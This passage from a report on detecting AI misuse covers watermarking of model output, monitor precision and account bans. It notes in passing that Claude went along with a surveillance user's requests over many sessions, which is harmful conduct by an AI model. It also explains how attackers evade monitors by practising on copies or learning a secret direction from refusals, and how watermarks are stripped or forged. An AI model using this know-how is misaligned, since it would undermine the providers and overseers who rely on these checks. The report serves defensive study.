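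At its peak the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy software company could easily send that many, so the volume from any one account wouldn't have proved misuse. But the requests also contained the same inserted instruction, and many accounts had disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Anthropic looks for irregular account data like this and also uses classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities.

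Anthropic then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so that it can act against all of them together. In this campaign, when Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second, and Anthropic doesn't report when the campaign ended. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese AI developers, so tracing a shared network may identify a reseller but not its customer. Because Anthropic competes with these companies, outside confirmation of its attributions would be useful.

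### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Individual cases can't show what misuse usually looks like. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

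| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users had AI help them prepare attacks, and 560 used it to develop malware. Far fewer used it to move through a network after breaking in. But Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excluded accounts that Anthropic closed after one blatant request. The figures also reflect what Anthropic's monitors are good at finding, so 67% isn't an estimate for attackers in general.

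Guru and colleagues also gave every user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The number of methods a user used correlated only weakly with that score (0.27). The highest-scoring user, responsible for an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 methods, compared with a median of 16. But dozens of medium-risk users used a similar number, and several low-risk users used more than 30.

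This user stood out because they had set up Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. A reviewer who only counted kinds of suspicious activity would have rated this user, the most dangerous in the study, as medium-risk. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect these chains of autonomous steps.

The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think users are moving towards riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

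### OpenAI's "false front" operations

Operators may also reveal a campaign through their own office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence campaigns that hid behind invented people or organisations. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

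The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what it published seems to have been the employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A monitor looking for AI-written propaganda would have found little in those publications.

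According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to create some fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with it. Progress reports can look like ordinary office writing, but these described the campaign from the inside. They provided information about influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

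People reporting to a boss have reasons to exaggerate, however, so their claims of success need checking against other sources. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't verify the millions of views or likes that an election-manipulation business in Malaysia recorded on its own dashboard for one politician's account. A provider may see in great detail how an operation was planned but still know little about what it achieved.

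### Misuse that nobody has counted

All these cases come from companies reporting on their own services. Anthropic states that it selected the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. A company may also prefer cases that ended well, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard reporting requirements that would limit its choice. The published cases are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen and that investigators can find them, but they can't show which kinds are most common or what share the companies catch.

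Some cases show that internal monitoring misses things. Anthropic did not discover a Russian operation that was producing daily content for a radio station in the Central African Republic until the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off. A tip from OpenAI led the company to a user in Kenya who was writing batches of 50 political posts meant to look spontaneous. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied with the user's requests over many sessions before anyone intervened.

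In the invented example at the start, the monitor missed two of the 20 harmful conversations. A real provider doesn't know how many harmful conversations there are. It could estimate the number by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but if misuse occurred in one conversation in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one case. Even then, they might not recognise it, since a price quote from the Moscow design bureau would look like any other.

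A provider can get a somewhat better idea by examining all of a particular group's activity, whether or not a monitor flagged it. Anthropic did this with 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both beneficial and harmful uses. The search still covered only accounts that Anthropic had connected to those institutions.

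## Watermarks as evidence of misuse

A provider's records cover only what happens on its own service. When a user publishes a fabricated news story, the first person to notice may be a journalist who can't tell which model or account produced it. If the provider watermarks its model's output, an investigation can start from the published story.

In a hypothetical case, a journalist finds a website of fabricated reports about a failing bank and sends them to a provider. The provider runs its watermark detector and gets a match. If all its users share one secret key, the match is evidence only that its model helped write the reports, and the provider must search its stored conversations to find out who requested them. If every account has its own key, the match can point to an account, and an investigator then reads that account's records to learn what the user was doing.

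The investigator still has to do that reading, because a provider's watermark also marks harmless output. The bank's own press release could carry the same watermark as the fabricated reports. A watermark is evidence that a particular model produced the content and, if each account has its own watermark key, that a particular account did. Whether the content is misuse depends on what it says and how someone used it. The account's owner may not be responsible either, as when the hacktivist used stolen API keys.

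### Counting favoured words

A language model often has several good options for its next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key influences the choice, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with the key can check for.

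Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. It repeats the same steps for every word (strictly, every token):

- The software combines the secret key with the last few words of the text and uses the result to start a random number generator.
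- The generator marks a share γ of the model's vocabulary as favoured. Different preceding words lead to a different favoured set.
- The software slightly raises the probability of every favoured word, and the model then chooses as usual.

Anyone with the key can repeat the first two steps on a finished text and count the favoured words. They need neither the model nor the user's prompt. In an unmarked text of T words, about γT should be favoured by chance. The test measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds that number, relative to the usual amount of chance variation:

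z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Suppose one of the reports about the bank has 200 words, γ is 0.5, and 130 words are favoured. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. So z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.24. According to the normal distribution, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

A score of 4.24 is strong evidence about a single report that a journalist already suspects. It is much weaker evidence if the provider found the report by searching the web for matches. If the provider tested 10 million unmarked texts and counted every score of at least 4.24 as a match, it would get about 110 false matches.

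The test provides only weak evidence for short texts. Suppose a scam message has 20 words, of which 13 are favoured, the same 65% share as in the report. About one in eight unmarked messages would have at least that many favoured words by chance. Investigators can sometimes get stronger evidence by testing several messages together, since ten such messages contain 130 favoured words out of 200. But they need some other reason to think that the messages have the same source, and they have to choose them before seeing the scores.

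A watermark's signal is also weaker when the model had less choice about which words to use. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" is right, so a watermark can't influence the next word. Code allows fewer free choices than most prose. This seriously limits the use of watermarks in investigating cyber misuse, because most of the banned users in Guru and colleagues' study had used AI to develop malware.

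Proofread text may contain too few of the model's own words for the test to detect the watermark. A translation contains much more evidence of the watermark, because the model chooses every word. Messages from the recruitment scammers who asked Claude to polish their English would fall between the two, depending on how much of each message Claude replaced.

### False matches in ordinary text

The figure of one in 90,000 assumes that the count of favoured words follows a normal distribution and that every word is an independent trial. Fernandez and colleagues tested these assumptions on 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long, using ten different keys. This gave a million results for each version of the watermark, whereas earlier studies had checked false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, far too few to measure such a small rate. The detectors flagged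 far more passages than the theory predicted.

One reason was that the normal distribution only approximates the true odds, and does so badly for short or repetitive texts. The binomial distribution gives the exact odds. With γ at 0.5, finding at least 130 favoured words in 200 is as likely as getting at least 130 heads in 200 coin tosses, which is about 1 in 75,000. The search of 10 million unmarked texts would therefore produce about 133 false matches instead of 110.

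Repetition caused more errors. If a phrase occurs 40 times, the same preceding words produce the same favoured set each time, so the next word is favoured either all 40 times or never. A simple count treats this as 40 pieces of evidence instead of one. In a 200-word text, if the repeated word is favoured and so are about half of the other 160 words, the total will be about 120, which gives a z of 2.83. The simple test would put the chance of a total that high at about 1 in 430, although the repeated word had an even chance of being favoured.

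In one unmarked Wikipedia passage about thrips, a genus of insects, a long run of repeated tokens produced a supposed false positive probability of 1 in 10²¹. Fernandez and colleagues corrected for this by counting each combination of a word and its preceding words only once. With this correction and exact probabilities, the observed false positive rates matched the predicted ones almost perfectly, except in a version where the favoured set of tokens never changes. There, the predicted rate was still slightly too low.

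### Where SynthID stands

SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing AI companies have to a shared system. It alters the pixels in images and video and the frequencies in audio, so the signal can survive a screenshot or re-save that would remove a label stored with the file. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*.

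In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check an image, video or audio file for SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will join them. A negative result doesn't show that a person made the file, since the file may come from another company's model or have lost its watermark through heavy editing. The site's terms forbid automated bulk checks, so a journalist can test one suspicious video but can't use the site to scan a whole social network.

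The website's documents give no error rates. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published figures for a version of the image watermark meant for outside partners. It detected 99.72% of marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even after the most damaging alterations they tested, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The result is impressive, but it comes from the developer's own tests. At that false positive rate, a million unmarked images would produce 1,000 false matches. Google says people currently make about a million checks a day, and describes false detections on the new website as very rare.

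The website doesn't check text. Anthropic watermarks Claude's writing with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text changes the source of the randomness in word choice rather than making some words more likely. The model samples candidate words according to its normal probabilities, and numbers calculated from the key determine which one wins a series of knockout rounds, called layers.

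The test is very similar to counting favoured words. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, explains that in an unmarked text each word gets the equivalent of one fair coin toss per layer. With n words and m layers, the basic test is

z = (average − 1/2) / √(1/(4mn))

where the average is the share of tosses that came up heads. With a single layer, this is the same formula as before with γ at 0.5. With 30 layers and 200 words there are 6,000 tosses, so an average of just 52.7% gives a z of about 4.2.

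Tests have found that watermarking reduces the quality of a model's output slightly or not at all, although some critics argued that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Fernandez and colleagues found that the favoured-word method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 20.5 to 19.1, and a 30-billion-parameter model's score by about half a point. They found almost no change with a method that, like SynthID-Text, only replaces the source of randomness. Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings.

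By November 2026 Claude was watermarking much of its text, but most people still could not test for the mark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic had promised in August to offer a detection service soon. In October OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and let developers who use its API choose whether to do the same (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The journalist with the fabricated bank reports would therefore probably need the provider's help to test them, and would first have to guess which provider to ask.

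Even a match would not directly identify a user. Anthropic states that nothing in Claude's watermark or its key identifies a person, an organisation or a chat. The watermark also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### Giving each account its own key

A provider could make the watermark more specific by giving each account a separate key. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested how well this would identify the source of an output. It covered nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, with up to 16 accounts or organisations generating content from the same prompts. None of the watermarks contained a name or number, so only the keys distinguished the accounts or organisations.

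Someone who has all the keys and knows who holds each one can run the detector with each key and choose the highest score. Aremu and colleagues call this person an internal observer, who could work for the provider, a platform or a public authority. The observer names a source only if the highest score also passes that key's threshold, which the researchers set to give a 1% false positive rate. With 16 keys, every method correctly attributed at least 96% of the outputs.

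The 1% applies to each key separately. Suppose a provider has 1,000 keys and tests a text that none of its accounts produced. Each key has a 1% chance of a false match, so the provider should expect about ten. Choosing the highest score reduces the ten to one, but that one is still wrong. If the keys' results are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^M

where p is the false positive rate per key and M is the number of keys. For 1,000 keys at 1%, this comes to more than 99.99%. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, the provider has to reduce the rate per key to about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. For a 200-word text with γ at 0.5, exact probabilities give these requirements:

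| Number of keys | Expected false matches per text at 1% per key | Rate per key for 1% overall | Favoured words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 117 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.063% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 131 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001% | 140 |

The report with 130 favoured words would have been a convincing match if all accounts shared one key, but it falls just short of the corrected threshold when each of 1,000 accounts has its own. That threshold still allows a 1% chance of a false match for each text tested, so a search of 10 million unmarked texts could link up to 100,000 of them to innocent accounts.

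The number of favoured words needed rises fairly slowly as the number of users grows, so a long text with a strong watermark can still identify one account among many. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each produced 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens, and estimated the results for larger numbers of users. They limited the overall false positive rate to one in a million. With the favoured-word method, the share of texts they could trace to their source fell from 69% among 10 users to 55% among 10,000. They made no false accusations at that threshold.

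The results suggest that a provider could trace a good share of longer texts to accounts without many false accusations, if it corrects for the number of keys. However, these texts were unedited, and a provider would still need other evidence before acting on an attribution.

### Tracking people by their watermarks

Aremu and colleagues argue that separate keys can reveal something new even when a provider already records what each account generated, because the watermark, unlike those records, goes wherever the content does. If a provider gives an authority its detector and list of keys for one investigation, the authority could keep identifying the same users' posts wherever it finds them, without further access to the accounts, for as long as the keys remain in use.

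Someone without any keys may also be able to learn an account's watermark. Aremu and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on outputs whose sources were known, then used it to identify which of 16 sources had produced new outputs. Its accuracy was 11.3% with 100 training examples per source and 73% with 4,000, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. An image classifier reached 91% with 4,000 examples per source. Accuracy dropped almost to chance when the researchers removed the watermarks or gave every source the same key, so the classifiers must have been detecting the effects of the keys.

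This could expose, for example, a dissident who publishes AI-assisted articles under their own name and others anonymously. But few people publish thousands of outputs for an observer to learn from, and the outsider experiment covered only one text watermark and one image watermark. Each source's image key also had its own watermark shape and settings, not just its own random number. Aremu and colleagues didn't test whether editing the content would hide its source.

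In another test, the classifier had to pick out one target among 16 sources. It recognised all 100 of the target's texts but wrongly attributed 48 of the other 1,500 to the target, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the target had written one in every 1,000 texts online, about 97% of the matches would be wrong. A match would therefore be poor evidence against anyone, but an authority that doesn't mind mistakes could still use the method to draw up a list of suspects.

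Providers can reduce the risk by giving a group of accounts the same key, although a match then identifies only the group. They can also change keys regularly, so that an observer can't link old and new content without knowing which keys belong together. Restricting access to the detector limits who can use it to trace accounts, but it doesn't stop outsiders who learn the pattern from published content. Aremu and colleagues suggest that watermarks designed to be statistically undetectable without the key might help with that, but they haven't tested the idea.

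### Lost marks, forged marks and open-weight models

People who misuse a model have a reason to remove its watermark. Anthropic expects Claude's text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and OpenAI also found in tests that editing can weaken its text watermark. Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect by randomly replacing about 30% of the tokens in watermarked texts. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of texts detected fell from 76% to 3% with one setting of the favoured-word method. With a stronger setting, which distorted the original writing more, it fell from 88% to 58%. A watermark will therefore tend to catch people who publish the model's output unchanged and miss those who edit it heavily.

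A forged watermark is more dangerous for innocent users. Researchers have shown that someone who studies enough marked outputs can sometimes imitate the signal in content that the model never produced. Changing a few words in a genuine output may also reverse its meaning while leaving most of the signal in place. Either method could make a provider look responsible for something its model didn't write, or put the blame on a particular customer if customers have separate keys. The provider can check its records for the original output, if it still has them.

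Watermarks are also easy to avoid with open-weight models. The software that chooses each word normally adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can change that software to leave it out. Researchers have proposed building watermarks into the weights instead, but anyone who has the weights can modify them too. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that something was made without AI, particularly when the suspect can run their own model.

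### Marking laws in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Since the same date, organisations that provide or use AI have also had duties to label AI content that looks authentic (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

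A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Anthropic, which signed it in July, says it has about 190 signatories. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who helped lead the drafting, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than that. The code's safeguards for detection services cover what they may be used for, who may have access and how long data may be kept.

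Companies differ in where they apply the EU rules. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it will mark text from new models worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI's announcement covers ChatGPT and Codex only in the EU. A scam network in Southeast Asia could therefore use unwatermarked ChatGPT text, even if its victims live in Europe.

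California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and legislators later postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer the public a free detection tool. Aremu and colleagues note that it also restricts the disclosure and retention of personal data about where content came from.

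Both laws are meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and neither requires a watermark that identifies the user's account. The laws should make it easier to find out which company's model produced a fabricated video, but the company would still have to find the user in its own records.

### A secret key for the provider's own monitor

Watermarking can also help a provider detect misuse before any content leaves its service. Many companies use monitors that anyone can download, so an attacker can practise on a copy in private. An attack that gets past the copy will also get past the provider's monitor. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* by giving each provider's monitor a secret key.

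The key determines a random direction, w, in the space of the model's activations, the internal numbers that an activation probe reads. The researchers then train the model further so that its activations move towards w when it writes something that breaks a rule, and away from w when it writes something harmless. The training also penalises changes to the model's word probabilities, so its answers should stay much the same, and users see no watermark in the text.

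While the model answers, the monitor compares the activations h for each token with the secret direction:

similarity = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. The monitor averages these values over the answer and flags it if the average passes a threshold. Later tokens get more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they continue. An ordinary probe detects a pattern that the model already has, so an attacker can find the same pattern by training another probe. The secret direction is arbitrary, so an attacker who builds a copy of the monitor has to guess it and ends up with a different one.

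Aremu and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. When attackers had practised on a copy with the wrong key, the watermark monitor missed an average of 37% of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate. Two text classifiers and an ordinary probe missed 79% to 93% of harmful answers from attackers who had practised on similar monitors. Against attackers who hadn't practised, the watermark monitor did best on three of four kinds of attack but still missed 34% to 68% of harmful answers.

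The extra training slightly reduced the model's abilities, with the largest loss, 2.2 percentage points, on a coding benchmark. The provider can use a different secret direction for each rule, so that a flag shows which rule the answer broke. In a test with 20 invented people whose secrets the model had memorised, the monitor identified whose secret the model had disclosed 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Unlike a watermark in published text, this kind gives the provider evidence that an answer was harmful, but not that the user intended harm.

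A false positive rate of 1% would be high for a public service. It is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused in its month-long trial. The experiments also assumed that attackers never learn whether the monitor has flagged them. If a provider visibly stops each flagged answer, attackers can learn about the secret direction from the interruptions, so the method may work better for flagging answers for later review than for blocking them.

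## How accurate a detection must be before anyone acts on it

In the invented example at the start, where 2% of conversations were misuse, just over a quarter of the monitor's flags were correct. The share is far smaller when misuse is rarer. If 100 out of a million conversations are misuse, a monitor with a 93% detection rate flags 93 of them. With a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 50,000 legitimate conversations, so only about 0.2% of its flags are correct.

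Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all conversations that is misuse and gets flagged. The denominator adds the share that is legitimate but gets flagged too. When b is very small, f must also be very small, or the wrong flags outnumber the right ones.

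If the provider reduces the false positive rate to 0.05%, the monitor flags about 500 legitimate conversations and precision rises to 16%. The provider can then run a second check on the flagged conversations. If that check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, precision rises to 94%.

| | Misuse flagged | Legitimate use flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a 5% false positive rate | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
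| Monitor with a 0.05% false positive rate | 93 | 500 | 16% |
| The 0.05% monitor and a second check | 84 | 5 | 94% |

These rates are illustrative. The 93% and 5% are close to what Alfano and colleagues measured for the Iris probe, and 0.05% is the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused. Neither team reported a monitor that achieved 93% and 0.05% together. At its stricter setting, Iris detected 80% of harmful test conversations and flagged about 1% of harmless ones. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess.

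### Why the base rate matters so much

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right in about 99.99% of these conversations and catch no misuse. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same problem for rare events.

A detector can also score well on a more careful measure and still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an outsider takes control of someone else's AI agent. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure, the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless case. But when 2% of cases were attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, about one alert in 250 would be right.

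The choice of base rate can decide whether a monitor looks useful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%, based on the rate of malicious user queries. It classes a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met both conditions could have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.003%, roughly 870 times lower.

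Benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids measures that depend on the base rate. It compares monitors by how much misuse each detects while flagging less than 10% of harmless conversations. This makes the comparison fair, but a provider could hardly use such a setting, because a 10% false positive rate would mean about 100,000 false flags in a million conversations.

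### Checking the flags again

It is easier to see what a second check adds by using odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Before any flag, the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the monitor with the 0.05% false positive rate multiplies them by 1,860, to about 1 to 5. A flag from the second check multiplies them by another 90, to about 17 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

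The second multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently, meaning that when the monitor wrongly flags a legitimate conversation, the second check is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, gives an example in which an independent second check raises precision from 14% to 57%. It also warns that two checks based on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts, so prompting one model twice adds delay without adding a second detector.

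Suppose 50 of the 500 false flags come from security professionals whose requests resemble attacks, and the second check keeps 45 of those flags. It keeps 1% of the other 450, or about five. The provider then has 84 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so precision is 63% instead of 94%. If the second check kept half of all the false flags, precision would be only 25%.

The second stage of Anthropic's system refused less than 1% of the traffic that the probe passed to it, so removing 99% of the false flags may be realistic. However, Anthropic needed both stages to reach a refusal rate of 0.05%. In the example, the second check has to remove 99% of the false flags that remain at that point, and those are probably the hardest cases.

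Checks that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend combining probes, classifiers, prompted models and human reviewers because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", although they knew of no research that had measured the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues later found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence that the combination misses fewer attacks. It doesn't show that a probe and a classifier wrongly flag different legitimate users, which the 94% depends on.

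Adding detectors can reduce precision if the provider merges their scores instead of requiring each one to flag the case. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's flags would be right, compared with 13% of the flags from a combination of several detectors. The combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times the single detector's.

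A system can become more precise and still refuse more legitimate requests. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a test of 5,000 requests, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Adding a language model as a reviewer raised the precision of automatic refusals from 55% to 95% and reduced the share of traffic waiting for human review from 68.5% to 38.6%. But the number of legitimate requests refused automatically rose from 23 to 72.

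The counts imply that about 70% of the test requests were attacks. If the error rates stayed the same and only one request in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 0.1% of the automatic refusals would be right.

### How sure a provider needs to be

How much precision a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is misuse, C the cost of acting wrongly, and H the harm prevented by acting rightly. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C and prevents p × H. Acting is worthwhile when

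p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

This is a standard result in machine learning, and Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out the theory behind it.

Suppose a user is flagged for a possible scam. The table shows each harm as a multiple of the harm done by one brief, mistaken pause. The numbers are invented, but the order of the four actions should be fairly realistic.

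| Action | C | H | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the reply for another check | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Ban | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| Referral to the police | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

A ban prevents more harm than a pause because it also stops later scam messages, at least until the scammer opens another account. A referral might stop the scammer altogether, but a mistaken one could expose an innocent person to a criminal investigation.

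Flags from the monitor with 0.2% precision don't justify any of these actions. At 16% precision, the provider can pause the reply or switch to a weaker model, even though about five in six flags will be wrong. If an independent second check raises precision to 94%, the provider can ban the user, but the evidence is still slightly too weak for a referral. If the checks share mistakes and precision is only 63%, the provider shouldn't ban anyone on this evidence alone.

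A provider can take a mild action on weak evidence mainly because it can quickly reverse the action. A mistaken pause delays the user by a few minutes, during which the provider can run a second check. A mistaken ban may cut the user off from work and saved conversations until somebody corrects it, and a provider can't take back information it has given to the police.

H should include only the harm that an action prevents beyond what milder actions already prevent. If a pause has already stopped a scam message, H for a ban should exclude the harm that message would have caused.

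C and H are hard to quantify. The wrongly banned user bears most of C, and the scam's victims bear most of H. A provider that counts only its own losses could set the threshold much too low or much too high.

A provider can also make these judgements without stating them. When Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probe, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, there are about 10,000 times as many opportunities for a false alarm as for a missed attack. These weights then imply that one missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight. That corresponds to acting when the probability of an attack is at least about 0.1%.

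The rule also requires an actual probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless chunks equal weight when they trained Iris. Suppose a monitor trained this way gives accurate probabilities when half of all cases are harmful. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 means the probability that the case is harmful is about 1%. A provider that mistook the score for the probability could ban someone on evidence too weak to justify even a pause.

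### Evidence from an account's history

A single flag will rarely justify a ban, but several might. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, each with 20 conversations a month, and people use 1,000 of the accounts for misuse. Its monitor flags 5% of the conversations in those accounts, because many are harmless and it misses some of the harmful ones. It flags 0.05% of conversations in legitimate accounts.

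| Flags required in a month | Misuse accounts found | Legitimate accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 642 | 9,943 | 6% |
| At least 2 | 264 | 47 | 85% |
| At least 3 | 75 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

With two flags, the evidence is just strong enough for a ban under the invented costs above. Requiring a third flag would keep the 47 legitimate accounts from being banned, but the provider would miss another 189 misuse accounts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in surveillance systems that look for people with several suspicious characteristics. As a system requires more matches, the number of innocent people it flags falls very quickly. But once it requires more matches than a real target usually has, it misses more and more targets.

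The table assumes that the monitor's mistakes fall randomly across legitimate users. Suppose instead that the ordinary work of 1,000 legitimate users resembles misuse, and the monitor flags 5% of their conversations too. About 264 of them will have at least two flags in a month, so precision falls from 85% to 46%. Requiring three flags raises it only to 50%, and requiring more wouldn't help.

One harmless habit can produce many flags. A teacher might paste the same sample scam email into every lesson plan on internet safety. The first flag is some evidence of misuse, but the next ten add almost nothing, because the monitor would flag that email again whoever sent it. The provider can avoid overstating the evidence by counting the email once, just as a watermark test should count a repeated phrase only once.

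It then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a request to send the email to a list of real addresses. Attempted break-ins provided that evidence in the case of the Changsha espionage group.

A long harmless history can count in a user's favour. But it is weak reassurance if the user's behaviour suddenly changes, because someone may have stolen the account or its owner may have just started a scam.

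### Error rates on real traffic

All these calculations assume that a monitor makes mistakes as often on real traffic as it did in tests. But its false positive rate can vary greatly with the kind of conversation. At the same threshold, Iris flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless conversations from automated red teaming, and 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data. A million harmless conversations would produce about 5,600 false flags at the lowest of these rates and 69,000 at the highest.

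Detection rates also vary. At the stricter setting, Iris caught 92% of harmful conversations in the red-teaming data but only 73% in the deployment data. A provider that had tested Iris only on red-teaming conversations would have overestimated how much misuse it would catch in deployment. Similarly, one detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* caught 68% of attacks in the test, using a threshold meant to catch 80%.

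A provider can measure precision more directly by running the monitor on real traffic without acting on its flags, then having people review a random sample of the flagged conversations. If reviewers find that 32 of 200 are misuse, precision is about 16%, give or take five percentage points. The provider should repeat this for different groups of users, since the error rate can be acceptable on average but very high among, for example, security professionals. The sample can't show how much misuse the monitor missed, because it contains only flagged conversations.

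### When the possible harm is catastrophic

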